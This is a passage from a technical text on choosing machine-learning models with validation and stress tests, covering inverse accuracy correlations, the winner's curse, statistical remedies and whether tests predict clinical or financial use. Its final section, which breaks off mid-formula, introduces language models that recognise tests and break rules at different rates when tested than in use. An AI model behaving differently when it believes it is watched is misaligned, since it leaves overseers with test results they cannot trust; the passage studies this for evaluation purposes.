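Restriction of range and noise both push a correlation towards zero, but neither can make a positive relationship negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found negative relationships in Camelyon17, the collection that Miller and colleagues had listed as an exception. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. This produced 1,000 models. Among models from the same pretrained network, those with higher ordinary accuracy usually did worse on data from the new hospital.

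The range of ordinary accuracy was narrow, so another 24,000 models were trained with a method that encourages variety. These covered a wider range and made the pattern clearer. As ordinary accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose, then fell.

The same data may also explain why earlier studies missed the pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the falling trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because the models had similar ordinary accuracy but widely different accuracy at the new hospital. Researchers who keep only the models with the best validation score see just a thin slice of the plot, so they cannot discover that some of the discarded models were better under the shift.

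The 24,000 varied models were only linear classifiers on top of frozen networks, which limits how far the results generalise. But Teney and colleagues also trained standard networks with standard methods on five other datasets, and found some degree of negative correlation on four. Some of the cases they list from earlier research are less convincing. One is the experiment with 100 copies of BERT, for which McCoy and colleagues reported a wide spread of scores on HANS but no correlation.

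Teney and colleagues trace the negative correlations to what they call misspecification, which amounts to a structural conflict. They prove that it can occur even in linear regression. A numerical example shows how. Let Y = X + ε, where X is a reliable feature and ε is noise with variance 1. A second feature, Z = Y + αη, is a copy of the target with noise of its own, where η also has variance 1. Suppose α is 0.5 in training and 2 in use. A model that uses only X has an expected squared error of 1 in both settings. The best model for the training data predicts 0.2X + 0.8Z, and its expected squared error is

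0.2² + 0.8² α²

This comes to 0.2 in training and 2.6 in use. The model that relies on Z does much better than the other in validation, but much worse once Z becomes less reliable.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe another way for ordinary and shifted accuracy to become negatively correlated. The model must memorise wrong labels in its training data, and the data must contain features that are irrelevant to the task or spuriously related to it. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was spuriously related to the label, and added random label errors with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The correlation was positive without label errors, and positive but weaker when early stopping,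 stronger regularization or a smaller size kept networks from fitting all the wrong labels.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. It memorises a wrong label by putting small weights on many irrelevant features that together single out that example. These weights do little harm on ordinary data. But if a shift moves 1,000 features with weights of 0.01 by 0.5 each in the unfavourable direction, the total changes by 5, which would outweigh a margin of 2 from the relevant features and reverse the decision. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, more training data raised accuracy on ordinary data but lowered it on shifted data, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise.

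An error probability of 0.5 is far higher than most developers would accept in their data. In a second experiment, with coloured images of handwritten digits, the correlation turned negative only at the higher error rates. Sanyal and colleagues therefore showed that memorised errors can reverse the trend, but not that they often do so in practice.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies still find the positive trend among models of very different quality. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on gradually increasing changes, reports that ordinary and shifted accuracy rise together and that larger models do better on both. Within the DeiT3 family, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.358 after adjusting for ordinary accuracy, so size brought these models no benefit under the shift beyond what came with better ordinary accuracy.

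The trend is much weaker among models with similar ordinary accuracy. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested 3,000 designs of the vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, in three size groups of 1,000. Within a group, ordinary accuracy spanned 1.39 points on average, while accuracy on shifted data spanned 3.80 points on average and up to 11.85. In the group with the largest models, accuracy spanned 0.56 points on ImageNet but almost 8 points on ImageNet-D, a set of difficult computer-generated pictures.

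Ho and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Agreement was fairly high only for the mildest of their eight shifts. They also picked the design with the best ordinary accuracy at each of 30 model sizes, and these designs were generally not the best under a shift. The designs in each group took their weights from one large shared network, so 3,000 separately trained models might behave somewhat differently.

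Embedding dimension (the number of values that represent each patch of the image) predicted part of the residual in this study, but the validation score did not. In the middle size group, shifted accuracy formed two clusters. Most designs with an embedding dimension of 320 were in the lower cluster, while those with 384 or 448 tended to be in the upper one. A developer who knows of such a pattern can use it to decide which models to stress-test first.

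For other requirements, the relationship can change direction. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examines how well image classifiers detect inputs unlike their training data, which is a different skill from labelling those inputs correctly. Detection improved with ordinary accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) up to about 76%, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, then declined as accuracy rose further.

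*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a trade-off in two models that answer questions about images, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. As the share of fine-tuning examples with misleading cues rose from 0 to 100%, accuracy increased on new examples with such cues and fell on examples without them. If the ordinary validation set consisted mostly of examples without misleading cues, choosing by validation accuracy would favour the fine-tuned versions that handle such cues worst.

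The metric can also affect whether a line is useful. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, warns that accuracy may be too insensitive when some classes are much larger than others. It also compares models by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. If 95% of records belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class is 95% accurate. A strong correlation between two such accuracies may mostly reflect the size of the largest class.

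### Using validation to discard models

How far behind a model must be before a developer can discard it on validation alone depends on the size of the residual. If the slope is 1 and the residuals are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that the model with the higher validation score also does better on the stress test is

Φ(g / (√2 σ_e))

where g is the gap between the validation scores. With a residual spread of 2.4 points, a gap of 0.1 makes the choice barely better than a coin toss, at 51%. A gap of 1 point gives 62%, and it takes a gap of about 5.6 points to reach 95%. With a residual spread of 0.18 points, roughly what Jordan found on ObjectNet, 0.4 points would be enough. A developer therefore has to stress-test a varied sample of models before deciding how many of the rest to drop.

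The developer can use the same sample to check whether the relationship is positive. The sample should include versions from different stages of training, and the developer should plot each training run separately, because Teney and colleagues' negative trends disappeared when they pooled the runs. If the trend is negative, a strict validation cut-off will remove the models that best meet the requirement, and the developer will need the remedies for a structural conflict. On Camelyon17, methods that add knowledge about the task have beaten both the best ordinary accuracy and the best shifted accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

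If the trend is positive, the developer can first use validation scores to filter out models that trained badly or learned too little, without stress-testing them. But when a deployment requirement concerns something the validation data do not measure, validation scores are not a sound basis for choosing among the near-equal models that remain. The developer has to test each one for that requirement.

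## Errors that arise when a noisy stress test picks the model

Stress-test scores are estimates, often based on far fewer examples than validation scores. When a developer stress-tests every model with a nearly equal validation score, some will pass because the examples happened to suit them, and the model with the best stress-test score has usually benefited more from chance than the others.

### Passing a threshold by luck

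Stress sets are often small because the examples are rare or expensive. A clinic that has just bought a camera has few photographs from it, and a specialist has to label each one. The retinopathy experiment by D'Amour and colleagues had only 287 images from the unfamiliar camera.

Suppose a hospital requires 80% accuracy on a test of that size. A model's true accuracy p is what it would score on an unlimited supply of such images. On n images, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

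√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is about 2.4 points for p = 0.8 and n = 287. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% will pass about half the time. One with a true accuracy of 77% will pass about 12% of the time, so in a batch of 50 such models about six would pass on average, although none meets the requirement.

The hospital can raise the cut-off so that a model with a true accuracy of 80% passes only 5% of the time. The measured accuracy then has to reach about 80 + 1.645 × 2.4, or 84%. But this stricter rule also rejects a good model with a true accuracy of 84% half the time, and a model needs a true accuracy of about 87% to pass 95% of the time. If the hospital instead rejected only models that scored significantly below 80%, it would accept any model with a measured accuracy above about 76%, which would shift the risk to its patients.

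More images reduce both kinds of error, but the number needed grows quickly. The hospital would need about 4,200 images to pass a model with a true accuracy of 82% at least 95% of the time and one with a true accuracy of 80% at most 5% of the time.

### The best of 50 scores

Luck matters more when a developer tests many models and keeps the top scorer. Let s be the standard deviation of the models' true accuracies and e that of the errors in their scores. If both follow a bell curve and the errors are independent, the best of K scores lies on average

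κ_K √(s² + e²)

above the mean of the batch. Here κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.25 for K = 50. Only a fraction s² / (s² + e²) of this lead is real. The table applies the formula to 50 models and 287 images, with e = 2.4 points.

| Spread of true accuracy (points) | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 0.04 |
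| 1 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| 2.4 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 10.2 |

With a spread of 1 point and an average true accuracy of 77%, the winner would score about 83% on the test, but its true accuracy would be about 78%. It would comfortably pass the 80% threshold without meeting the requirement. When the models' true accuracies differ by several points, as those of the ResNet-50 copies did on pixelated photographs, selecting with even a small test yields a model much better than average.

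Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best score. In nine settings, with tests of 8 to 256 questions, Hu and Tang compared the share of the winner's lead that the formula predicted would be real with the share that was real. The two differed by 0.06 on average. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real.

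The formula treats the errors as independent, as if each model were tested on its own 287 images. Usually all the models take the same test, and unusually easy images raise every score together. This shared error does not affect which model wins, so e should include only the error specific to each model. If the shared error makes up three quarters of the error variance and the true spread is 1 point, the winner of 50 appears 3.5 points above average and is truly 1.5 above, a better choice than with independent errors. But the shared error still has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a whole batch of inadequate models could pass on an easy set of images.

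### Choosing with two examples per group

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show what happens when examples are extremely scarce. They compared five methods for correcting image classifiers that rely on a shortcut, such as a watermark that is usually bolder on pictures of smiling faces. They divided the images into four groups by label and shortcut, and averaged each model's accuracy over the groups. For four of the methods, they kept the version with the best average on the validation data, in effect using a stratified stress test to pick the model.

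Most of the validation sets had 200 images, with only two in each minority group, where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Accuracy on two images can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so one of these images moves the four-group average by 12.5 points. One uncorrected model, which looked for cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, made two errors in validation, both in the same minority group. It scored 0% on that group and 100% on the other three, for an average of 75%. On a balanced test set of 6,800 images, its average was 55.3%.

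Trying many settings makes such lucky results more likely. One of the methods, P-ClArC, removes the shortcut from the network's internal representation of an image. Delzer and Bender tried applying it at 13 places in the network, with two choices of class and two ways of representing the shortcut, for a total of at least 52 combinations. If every combination had a true accuracy of 50% on a minority group, about 13 of the 52 would still get both validation images right by chance.

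For P-ClArC, validation scores overstated test scores throughout and sometimes led to the wrong setting. In one version of a blond-hair recognition task, with gender as the shortcut, correcting after the first layer scored best on validation, but correcting after the sixth scored best on the test set. The chosen model scored 77.1%, barely above the uncorrected model's 76.2%. On images of ovarian follicles, the chosen model scored 76.6%, while a version that differed in only one setting scored 81.1%. The second gap is less certain because the test set had only about 150 images, and a few images in the smaller groups could account for it.

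Selection worked on simple artificial images of squares, probably because two examples can represent a group whose members hardly vary. It worked worst when the group labels were wrong. Delzer and Bender also tried assigning images to groups automatically, and in the watermark task only 20% of the shortcut labels in one minority group were correct. With those labels, the model selected for RR-ClArC, another correction method, scored 57.0%. One of the other top 20 candidates did about as well as the best model chosen with correct labels (68.7%), but no one could have known that from its validation score.

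The study used one starting classifier for each version of a dataset, so it shows that selection can fail this way but not how often it would fail with other seeds.

### Sample size, noise and the distance between candidates

How many examples a developer needs depends on how differently the candidates behave on them. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, analyse a choice between two known functions, one of which generated the data. The developer has n observations with random noise of standard deviation σ, and the two functions differ by a root-mean-square distance d at the observed points. The best possible test picks the right function with probability

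Φ(t/2), where t = √n · d / σ

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 69% for t = 1, 84% for t = 2 and 95% for t = 3.3. Doubling the distance therefore helps as much as halving the noise or collecting four times as many examples.

Aguilar and colleagues tested this on a sine curve. They fitted four kinds of regression to 200 noisy points from one stretch of the curve, then used extra points just beyond that stretch to pick the regression that would predict best much further along. They ran 300 trials for each of 144 combinations of the number of extra points, the noise level and the width of the strip that the points came from. The share of correct choices depended almost entirely on t, rising from 62% for t below 2 to 99.9% for t of 64 or more. At one noise level, 100 points from a narrow strip beside the training data led to the right choice 66% of the time, while 10 points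 from a strip 16 times as wide did so 91% of the time, because the regressions' predictions differed more in the wider strip.

The formula underestimates the t needed in practice, because it describes an ideal test between two known functions. Such a test would need a t of 1.8 to match cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data and was right 81% of the time. The rule Aguilar and colleagues used, which chose among four fitted regressions, needed a t of about 6. The formula also assumes numerical data with bell-shaped noise, so a clinic cannot use it to calculate how many photographs to collect.

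A developer who can afford only 300 labels will learn more about which model is better by labelling images on which the models disagree, as long as those images represent the requirement. But these images are probably harder than average, so scores on them would not estimate accuracy in the clinic. A test against an absolute threshold still needs a representative sample.

### Tuning against a known test

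The calculations so far cover one round of testing, but a developer whose model fails will change something and try again. If every version has a true accuracy of 77% and the errors are independent, ten attempts give a 71% chance of passing the hospital's 80% threshold at least once.

Hu and Tang measured the effect of reusing one test many times. In each round, a language model proposed four rewrites of its own instructions for a task, such as solving school maths problems. A program scored the rewrites on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then compared the final version's score on the fixed set with its accuracy on 600 questions not used in the choice. The score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions in the fixed set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Every accepted rewrite scored higher than the version it replaced, but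 after the first round only 4% to 39% of the proposed rewrites were real improvements.

Reusing the same questions may also keep a better model from replacing one that scored well partly by luck, because the better model has to exceed the inflated score. Hu and Tang found results consistent with this explanation but did not isolate the effect. In the one setting where they drew new questions for each round, the final result did not improve.

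A developer can also tune a model to features that all the test examples share. Suppose a test checks whether surgical ink affects a diagnosis, and every marked photograph in it has violet ink. The model fails, so the developer adds photographs with violet ink to the training data. The new model ignores violet ink and passes, but still treats blue ink as a sign of cancer. This violates the requirement that ink should not affect the diagnosis, but a larger test with only violet ink would not detect it. The tester needs photographs with ink colors that the developer did not train for.

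### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for selection bias is to choose the model on one stress set and score it again on a second, unused set. Selection cannot inflate the second score, but the extra set requires scarce data. If the hospital splits its 287 images in half, the standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.3 points. For 50 models with a true spread of 1 point and independent errors, the winner's true lead falls from 0.9 to 0.6 points.

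In Hu and Tang's experiments, testing on 64 untouched questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still wrong by about 6 points. They also tried choosing a rewrite of the instructions on one half of the questions and accepting it only if it won on the other half. This did not produce better final instructions than keeping the top scorer. An untouched set therefore reduces bias in the reported score but does not necessarily improve the choice. The set also stops being untouched if the developer retrains a model that failed on it and tests the model on it again.

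The hospital can instead keep all the images in one set and require a higher score for the winning model to pass. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the 50 models, so each may pass by luck only 0.1% of the time. The cut-off for an 80% requirement then rises from 84% to about 87%. This correction is valid however the models' errors are related, but a model with a true accuracy of 84% would pass only about 6% of the time. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a method that also allows for any relationship between the models but adapts to the amount of selection bias, so it should be less strict when one model is far ahead of the others.

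To decide which of two models is better, the developer should compare them image by image on the same test. As in McNemar's test, only the images that one model gets right and the other wrong count. If q is the share of such images and Δ the true gap in accuracy, the standard error of the measured gap is

√((q − Δ²) / n)

With q = 10%, a gap of 2 points and both models tested on the same 287 images, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, compared with about 3.3 if each model had its own 287 images. The chance that the better model scores higher rises from about 73% to 86%. Pairing requires no extra images, but the developer needs the result for each image, which a stakeholder who returns only a pass or a fail does not provide. A paired comparison also cannot show that either model meets the threshold. Hu and Tang warn that the usual guarantee of a paired test such as McNemar's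 does not hold if the developer first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the examples over many rounds.

Training with several seeds addresses a different error, judging a pipeline by one lucky model. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on the tissue images in Camelyon17, using five seeds for each version of the pipeline. The average AUC at the new hospital was 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.059 between seeds. When they applied an arbitrary colour change to the images, the average fell to 0.631, with a standard deviation of 0.074. If these figures are accurate and the scores follow bell curves, the worse pipeline would score higher about one time in ten if a developer trained one model each way. With five seeds each, that would happen about once in 500 comparisons.

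This approach requires five training runs instead of one. The hospital also still has to test the particular model it will use. Averaging the scores across seeds does not remove the error they share, because all the scores come from the same test.

To prevent tuning, a tester can limit the number of attempts at the kind of private pass-or-fail test that Lopez-Paz and colleagues allow. Suppose the limit is five and the developer stops at the first pass. Before each new attempt, the developer knows only that the earlier ones failed, so a Bonferroni correction for five models is enough, and the cut-off is about 85.5%. If the tester also revealed which images the model got wrong, the developer could adjust the model to those images, and this correction would no longer be valid.

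The tester can help the developer find faults by providing a separate practice set and revealing every error on it, but that requires more labelled images. The tester also has to collect a new private set after the fifth attempt, which is slow and expensive if the requirement concerns a rare condition or a camera that few clinics own.

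## Whether stress-test performance tracks performance in use

A private test with enough images prevents most selection errors. The hospital then has a reliable score on the tester's photographs, but it needs to know how well the model will do on its own patients. Direct evidence is scarce, so developers have to rely partly on comparisons between tests.

### What tracking would mean

A stress test can track performance in use as a ranking, meaning that candidates with higher stress scores also get better results in use, or as a threshold, meaning that models that pass perform adequately in use.

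A stress test's ranking of models can hold in use even when its pass threshold does not, and vice versa. Suppose three skin classifiers score 85%, 88% and 91% on a camera test with an 80% threshold. If they then score 60%, 66% and 72% in the clinic, the test ranked them correctly but passed three inadequate models. If they instead score 84%, 82% and 83%, passing all three was correct, but the model with the lowest test score did best in the clinic. A developer who deploys the top scorer relies on the ranking, while a hospital that accepts any passing model relies on the threshold.

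Checking the ranking requires running many candidate models on the same patients. The clinic can do this silently, by recording every model's answer while doctors act on only one or none. The clinic also needs the correct diagnoses, which are hard to get because doctors biopsy only moles that look suspicious. A cancer that the doctor and all the models missed may not be discovered for years. Silent running also doesn't measure how staff respond to the model's answers.

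Checking the threshold requires tracking how models that passed perform in use. If ten passing models all did well, the share of passing models that do badly could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 passing models without a failure. The results of models that failed the test matter too, because a pass adds little information if nearly every model does well in the clinic anyway. But hospitals have good reason not to use failed models on patients, and companies seldom publish what happened to the models they rejected.

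### Whether success on one test carries over to another

Comparing two tests is much cheaper, and it provides indirect evidence. If both closely track the same results in use, they must also agree with each other. Let a and b be the correlations of the two tests with results in use. The correlation between the tests is then at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two stress tests each have a correlation of 0.9 with results in use, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62, so two tests with a correlation of 0.3 cannot both track use that closely. But even two uncorrelated tests could each have a correlation of about 0.7 with results in use. Noise in the scores also lowers the correlation between tests, so weak agreement suggests, but does not prove, that at least one of them tracks use poorly.

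D'Amour and colleagues compared the language-inference tests across their 100 BERT models and found mostly weak correlations, except between some pairs of tests aimed at the same shortcut. This is consistent with the tests measuring different requirements, so a developer who cares about both word order and spelling errors has to test for both.

A model with better ordinary accuracy may do better on every test, which would make the tests seem to agree. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect from their comparison of shifted language-inference tests. For each test d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts a checkpoint's score s_d from its ordinary score s_ord. They then correlated what was left over:

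e_d = s_d − f_d(s_ord)

partial correlation of tests 1 and 2 = corr(e_1, e_2)

A positive partial correlation means that checkpoints that beat the prediction on one test also tend to beat it on the other. The same pair of tests could have a positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations weren't consistently stronger in larger models and didn't differ much between the two training collections.

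The final scores also show that a model can do well on one test and poorly on another. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a dataset of paired sentences that share many words, where guessing scores 50%. The ranking of models also depended on the test. OPT scored higher than the largest OLMo2 model on SciTail (76.8% to 60.7%) but lower on PAWS (49.7% to 69.6%).

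The study covers only one task and two model families, with at most 128 training examples per run. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. They also calculated the correlations across checkpoints from the same training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints tend to have similar scores. Two scores that drift slowly during training can correlate strongly by chance, positively or negatively, so some of the changes of sign may be accidental. A developer choosing between finished models needs the correlation across separate runs, which Boglioni and colleagues did not measure.

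Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They collected published scores for 84 recent language models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the possible combinations, and found that two numbers per model account for most of the pattern. Apart from constants, their method predicts model m's score on benchmark b from

logit(s_mb) ≈ u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2

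where logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)), the u's describe the model and the v's describe the benchmark. With scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, the method predicts a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. For 27 models that it had to predict from earlier releases only, the median error was 4.83 points.

Both results can be right, because the 84 models differ greatly in general ability, which creates strong correlations that disappear among models of nearly equal ability. Boglioni and colleagues deliberately removed general ability as a factor. An error of four points hardly matters when comparing a model that scores 40% with one that scores 80%, but it is larger than many of the differences between retrained copies. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that their predictions preserve 92.1% of pairwise rankings, but only with a margin of five points on the true scores. If a developer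 entered the nearly identical scores of 50 copies from one pipeline, their method would predict nearly identical results for all of them.

The published scores also come mainly from tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and tool use. These measure what a model can do, and may be poor evidence of whether it obeys a restriction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a predictable benchmark is still worth running, since it can show where a model fails. Their method could help a company decide which models to test further, but it can't replace the test of a deployment requirement.

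### Artificial and natural shifts

Testers often alter existing photographs, for example by adding artificial fog, because collecting new ones is expensive. Whether performance on such a test tracks performance in use depends partly on whether models respond to artificial fog as they do to real fog.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They called a shift natural if it used only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone had altered the images to test robustness. To keep general ability from dominating the comparison, they measured effective robustness:

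effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy that standard models with ordinary accuracy x typically reach. If models with 76% ordinary accuracy typically score 64% on a new collection of photographs, one that scores 66% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

They then took models with special robustness training or extra training data and compared their effective robustness on altered images with their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the new collection made in the same way as ImageNet. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions such as noise and blur, which means that one measure explained about 6% of the variance in the other. It was −0.05 for adversarial attacks, which compute tiny changes to an image that mislead a particular model.

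These figures come from averages over many alterations. Individually, brightness changes and Gaussian blur were more closely related to robustness on new collections. But no artificial test consistently predicted robustness across the natural shifts, and training on brightened or blurred images did not make models substantially more robust to new collections. A developer who trains on the alteration used in a test may therefore raise the test score without improving results in use, even if the test was informative before.

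Effective robustness can also mislead a developer who only wants the best model. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had, on average, 6.7 points of effective robustness to small changes between video frames. But the ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than a ResNet-50 without that training. Their accuracy fell less under the shift because it was lower to begin with.

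A test made of natural images can also mislead if the tester picks images that a particular model gets wrong. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They describe a similar case with Swag, a test of commonsense inference in language that was filtered in the same way. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Such a test is especially hard for models like the one used to build it, so a pass by a different kind of model is weak evidence that the model will do well in use.

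A more recent comparison supports artificial tests. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, all trained on the same collection of street photographs. They scored the models on copies of that collection's validation images with 15 artificial corruptions of medium strength, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes.

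| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every condition. Their correlation of 0.759 is compatible with Taori's 0.24 because they compared older and newer designs without adjusting for ordinary accuracy. The correlation among models with similar ordinary accuracy could be much lower.

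The individual results show that a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it can represent. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The standard brightness corruption makes a picture lighter, so it is an odd substitute for night. A tester with even a small set of real fog photographs could run several models on both real and artificial fog and compare the results before relying on the artificial images. The real photographs would also help set the threshold, because even if the two scores were perfectly correlated, a score of 70% in artificial fog could correspond to 70% or 40% in real fog.

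### From the laboratory to the clinic

Real photographs still leave out much of what happens in a clinic. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand, where Google was trying out a system to detect diabetic retinopathy. They found that social and environmental conditions affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. In NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, Beede recommends evaluating such technology in real clinics before deploying it widely.

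An accuracy test on readable images would not show, for example, how many images the system cannot read. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, 100 of them have the disease, and the model catches 91.4% of cases and clears 95.4% of healthy people. If every image is readable, it refers about 133 people to a specialist. If it can't read the images of 200 people and the clinic refers all of them as a precaution, the total rises to about 306, more than twice as many, even though the model's accuracy on readable images is the same.

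*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports encouraging results from a field study of 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The system gave its result and a referral recommendation on the spot, and regional retina specialists then checked every image. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists (p = 0.024). Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists.

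This is fairly strong evidence that a model can read images adequately under working conditions, and shows that the conditions in the eleven clinics gave no reason to expect failure everywhere. But the study excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph, and the specialists provided a safeguard that a busier programme might lack. It measured agreement with expert readings, not how many referred patients received treatment in time to save their sight. Both studies also followed a single system, so they cannot show whether another system with a higher stress-test score would have done better.

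### Later data and the choice of cut-off

In finance, researchers can simulate deployment of several models by testing them on records from a later period. Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, did this with 46,564 Bitcoin transactions, 9.8% of them labelled illicit. They compared logistic regression, a simple linear method, with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Each model gives a transaction a risk score, and investigators examine it if the score exceeds a cut-off. The loss counts both kinds of error:

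loss = C_FN × missed illicit transactions + C_FP × false alarms

They weighted a missed transaction 10 or 25 times as heavily as a false alarm and chose the cut-off that minimised the loss on the training data. They tested the models on a random 30% of all transactions and, separately, trained them on the first 34 of the 49 time periods and tested them on the last 15.

| Cost ratio | Test data | Loss, logistic regression | Loss, XGBoost | Reduction with XGBoost |
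|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random sample | 2,682 | 834 | 69% |
| 10 | Later periods | 5,359 | 3,488 | 35% |
| 25 | Random sample | 4,082 | 1,410 | 65% |
| 25 | Later periods | 7,579 | 7,521 | 1% |

The two test sets contain different transactions, so the losses are comparable only within a row. XGBoost's large advantage in ordinary validation almost disappeared on later data at the higher cost ratio, and shrank but remained substantial at the lower one. XGBoost was still the better model at both ratios, so validation ranked the models correctly but greatly overstated the difference between them.

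XGBoost lost much of its advantage because of the cut-off. In a further simulation, Bhatt and Sharma retrained both models before each period on the previous ten periods. At a cost ratio of 25, the average loss per period was 274 for XGBoost and 360 for logistic regression. With the best possible cut-off for each period, which nobody could have known in advance, the losses would have been 101 and 205. XGBoost was still much better at separating illicit transactions from legal ones, but a cut-off based on past data did not make full use of that ability. Resetting the cut-off for logistic regression on the latest two to seven periods did not help, and at the higher cost ratio it increased the average loss.

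A stress test that measures only how well a model ranks cases, as AUC does, would therefore miss an important cause of poor results. The tester should score the model with the cut-off that the user will apply, preferably on data from after the training period. Even this simulation is only a partial substitute for deployment, because it used one historical dataset with imperfect labels, and criminals could not change their behaviour in response to the models.

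### When using a model changes the outcome

The same historical test can give the wrong ranking if people act on a model's predictions and thereby change what it is trying to predict. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, shows this with a simple model of a financial market. A signal H predicts the next return Y, with random noise ε:

Y = H + ε

A forecaster predicts cH. With c = 1 it uses the full signal, and with c = 0.25 it is much more cautious. If traders act on the forecast, their orders push the return in the opposite direction:

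Y = H − γαcH + ε

where α measures how widely traders adopt the forecaster and γ how strongly their orders affect the return. The forecast minus the actual return is then (c(1 + γα) − 1)H − ε. If H has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error is

(c(1 + γα) − 1)² + σ²

On historical data α is zero, and the full forecaster is the best possible one. Schmitt's example uses γ = 1.35 and σ² = 0.25, which gives the full forecaster an error of 0.25 and the cautious one 0.81. At α = 1 the errors are 2.07 and 0.42, so the cautious forecaster does better. The ranking reverses once γα exceeds 0.6, which in this example happens at an adoption level α of about 0.44. Each forecaster's error assumes that traders adopt that forecaster, so the two errors are for different markets.

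Schmitt shows that this is mathematically possible but does not estimate γ for any real market. He cites evidence that trading signals lose predictive power once they become widely known, which fits the mechanism. He also proves that more historical data of the same kind cannot determine γ. If nobody acted on the forecasts in the past, every value of γ is consistent with the same records, just as every pair of β and D with the right difference fitted the early epidemic counts. To estimate γ, someone has to vary the actions, for instance by randomly changing the size of orders.

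The effect is negligible where predictions barely influence the outcome. For example, classifying a mole does not change whether it is cancerous. But a correct warning from the kidney-injury model may lead a doctor to treat the patient and prevent the injury. The warning would then appear as a false alarm in the hospital's records, so the more injuries the model helped prevent, the lower its measured precision could be. A hospital could estimate the model's benefit by showing the warnings in a randomly chosen half of its wards and comparing patient outcomes between the two halves.

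### Language models that recognise a test

Testing a language model can change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. Tests differ from ordinary use in many ways, such as their wording or implausibly tidy scenarios. If a model's output depends on these differences, its test results may not carry over to use.

Suppose that a model recognises a share r of test tasks as tests. It breaks a rule at rate v_test in those tasks and at rate v_use in all others. The tester will measure

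r × v_test + (1 − r) × v_use

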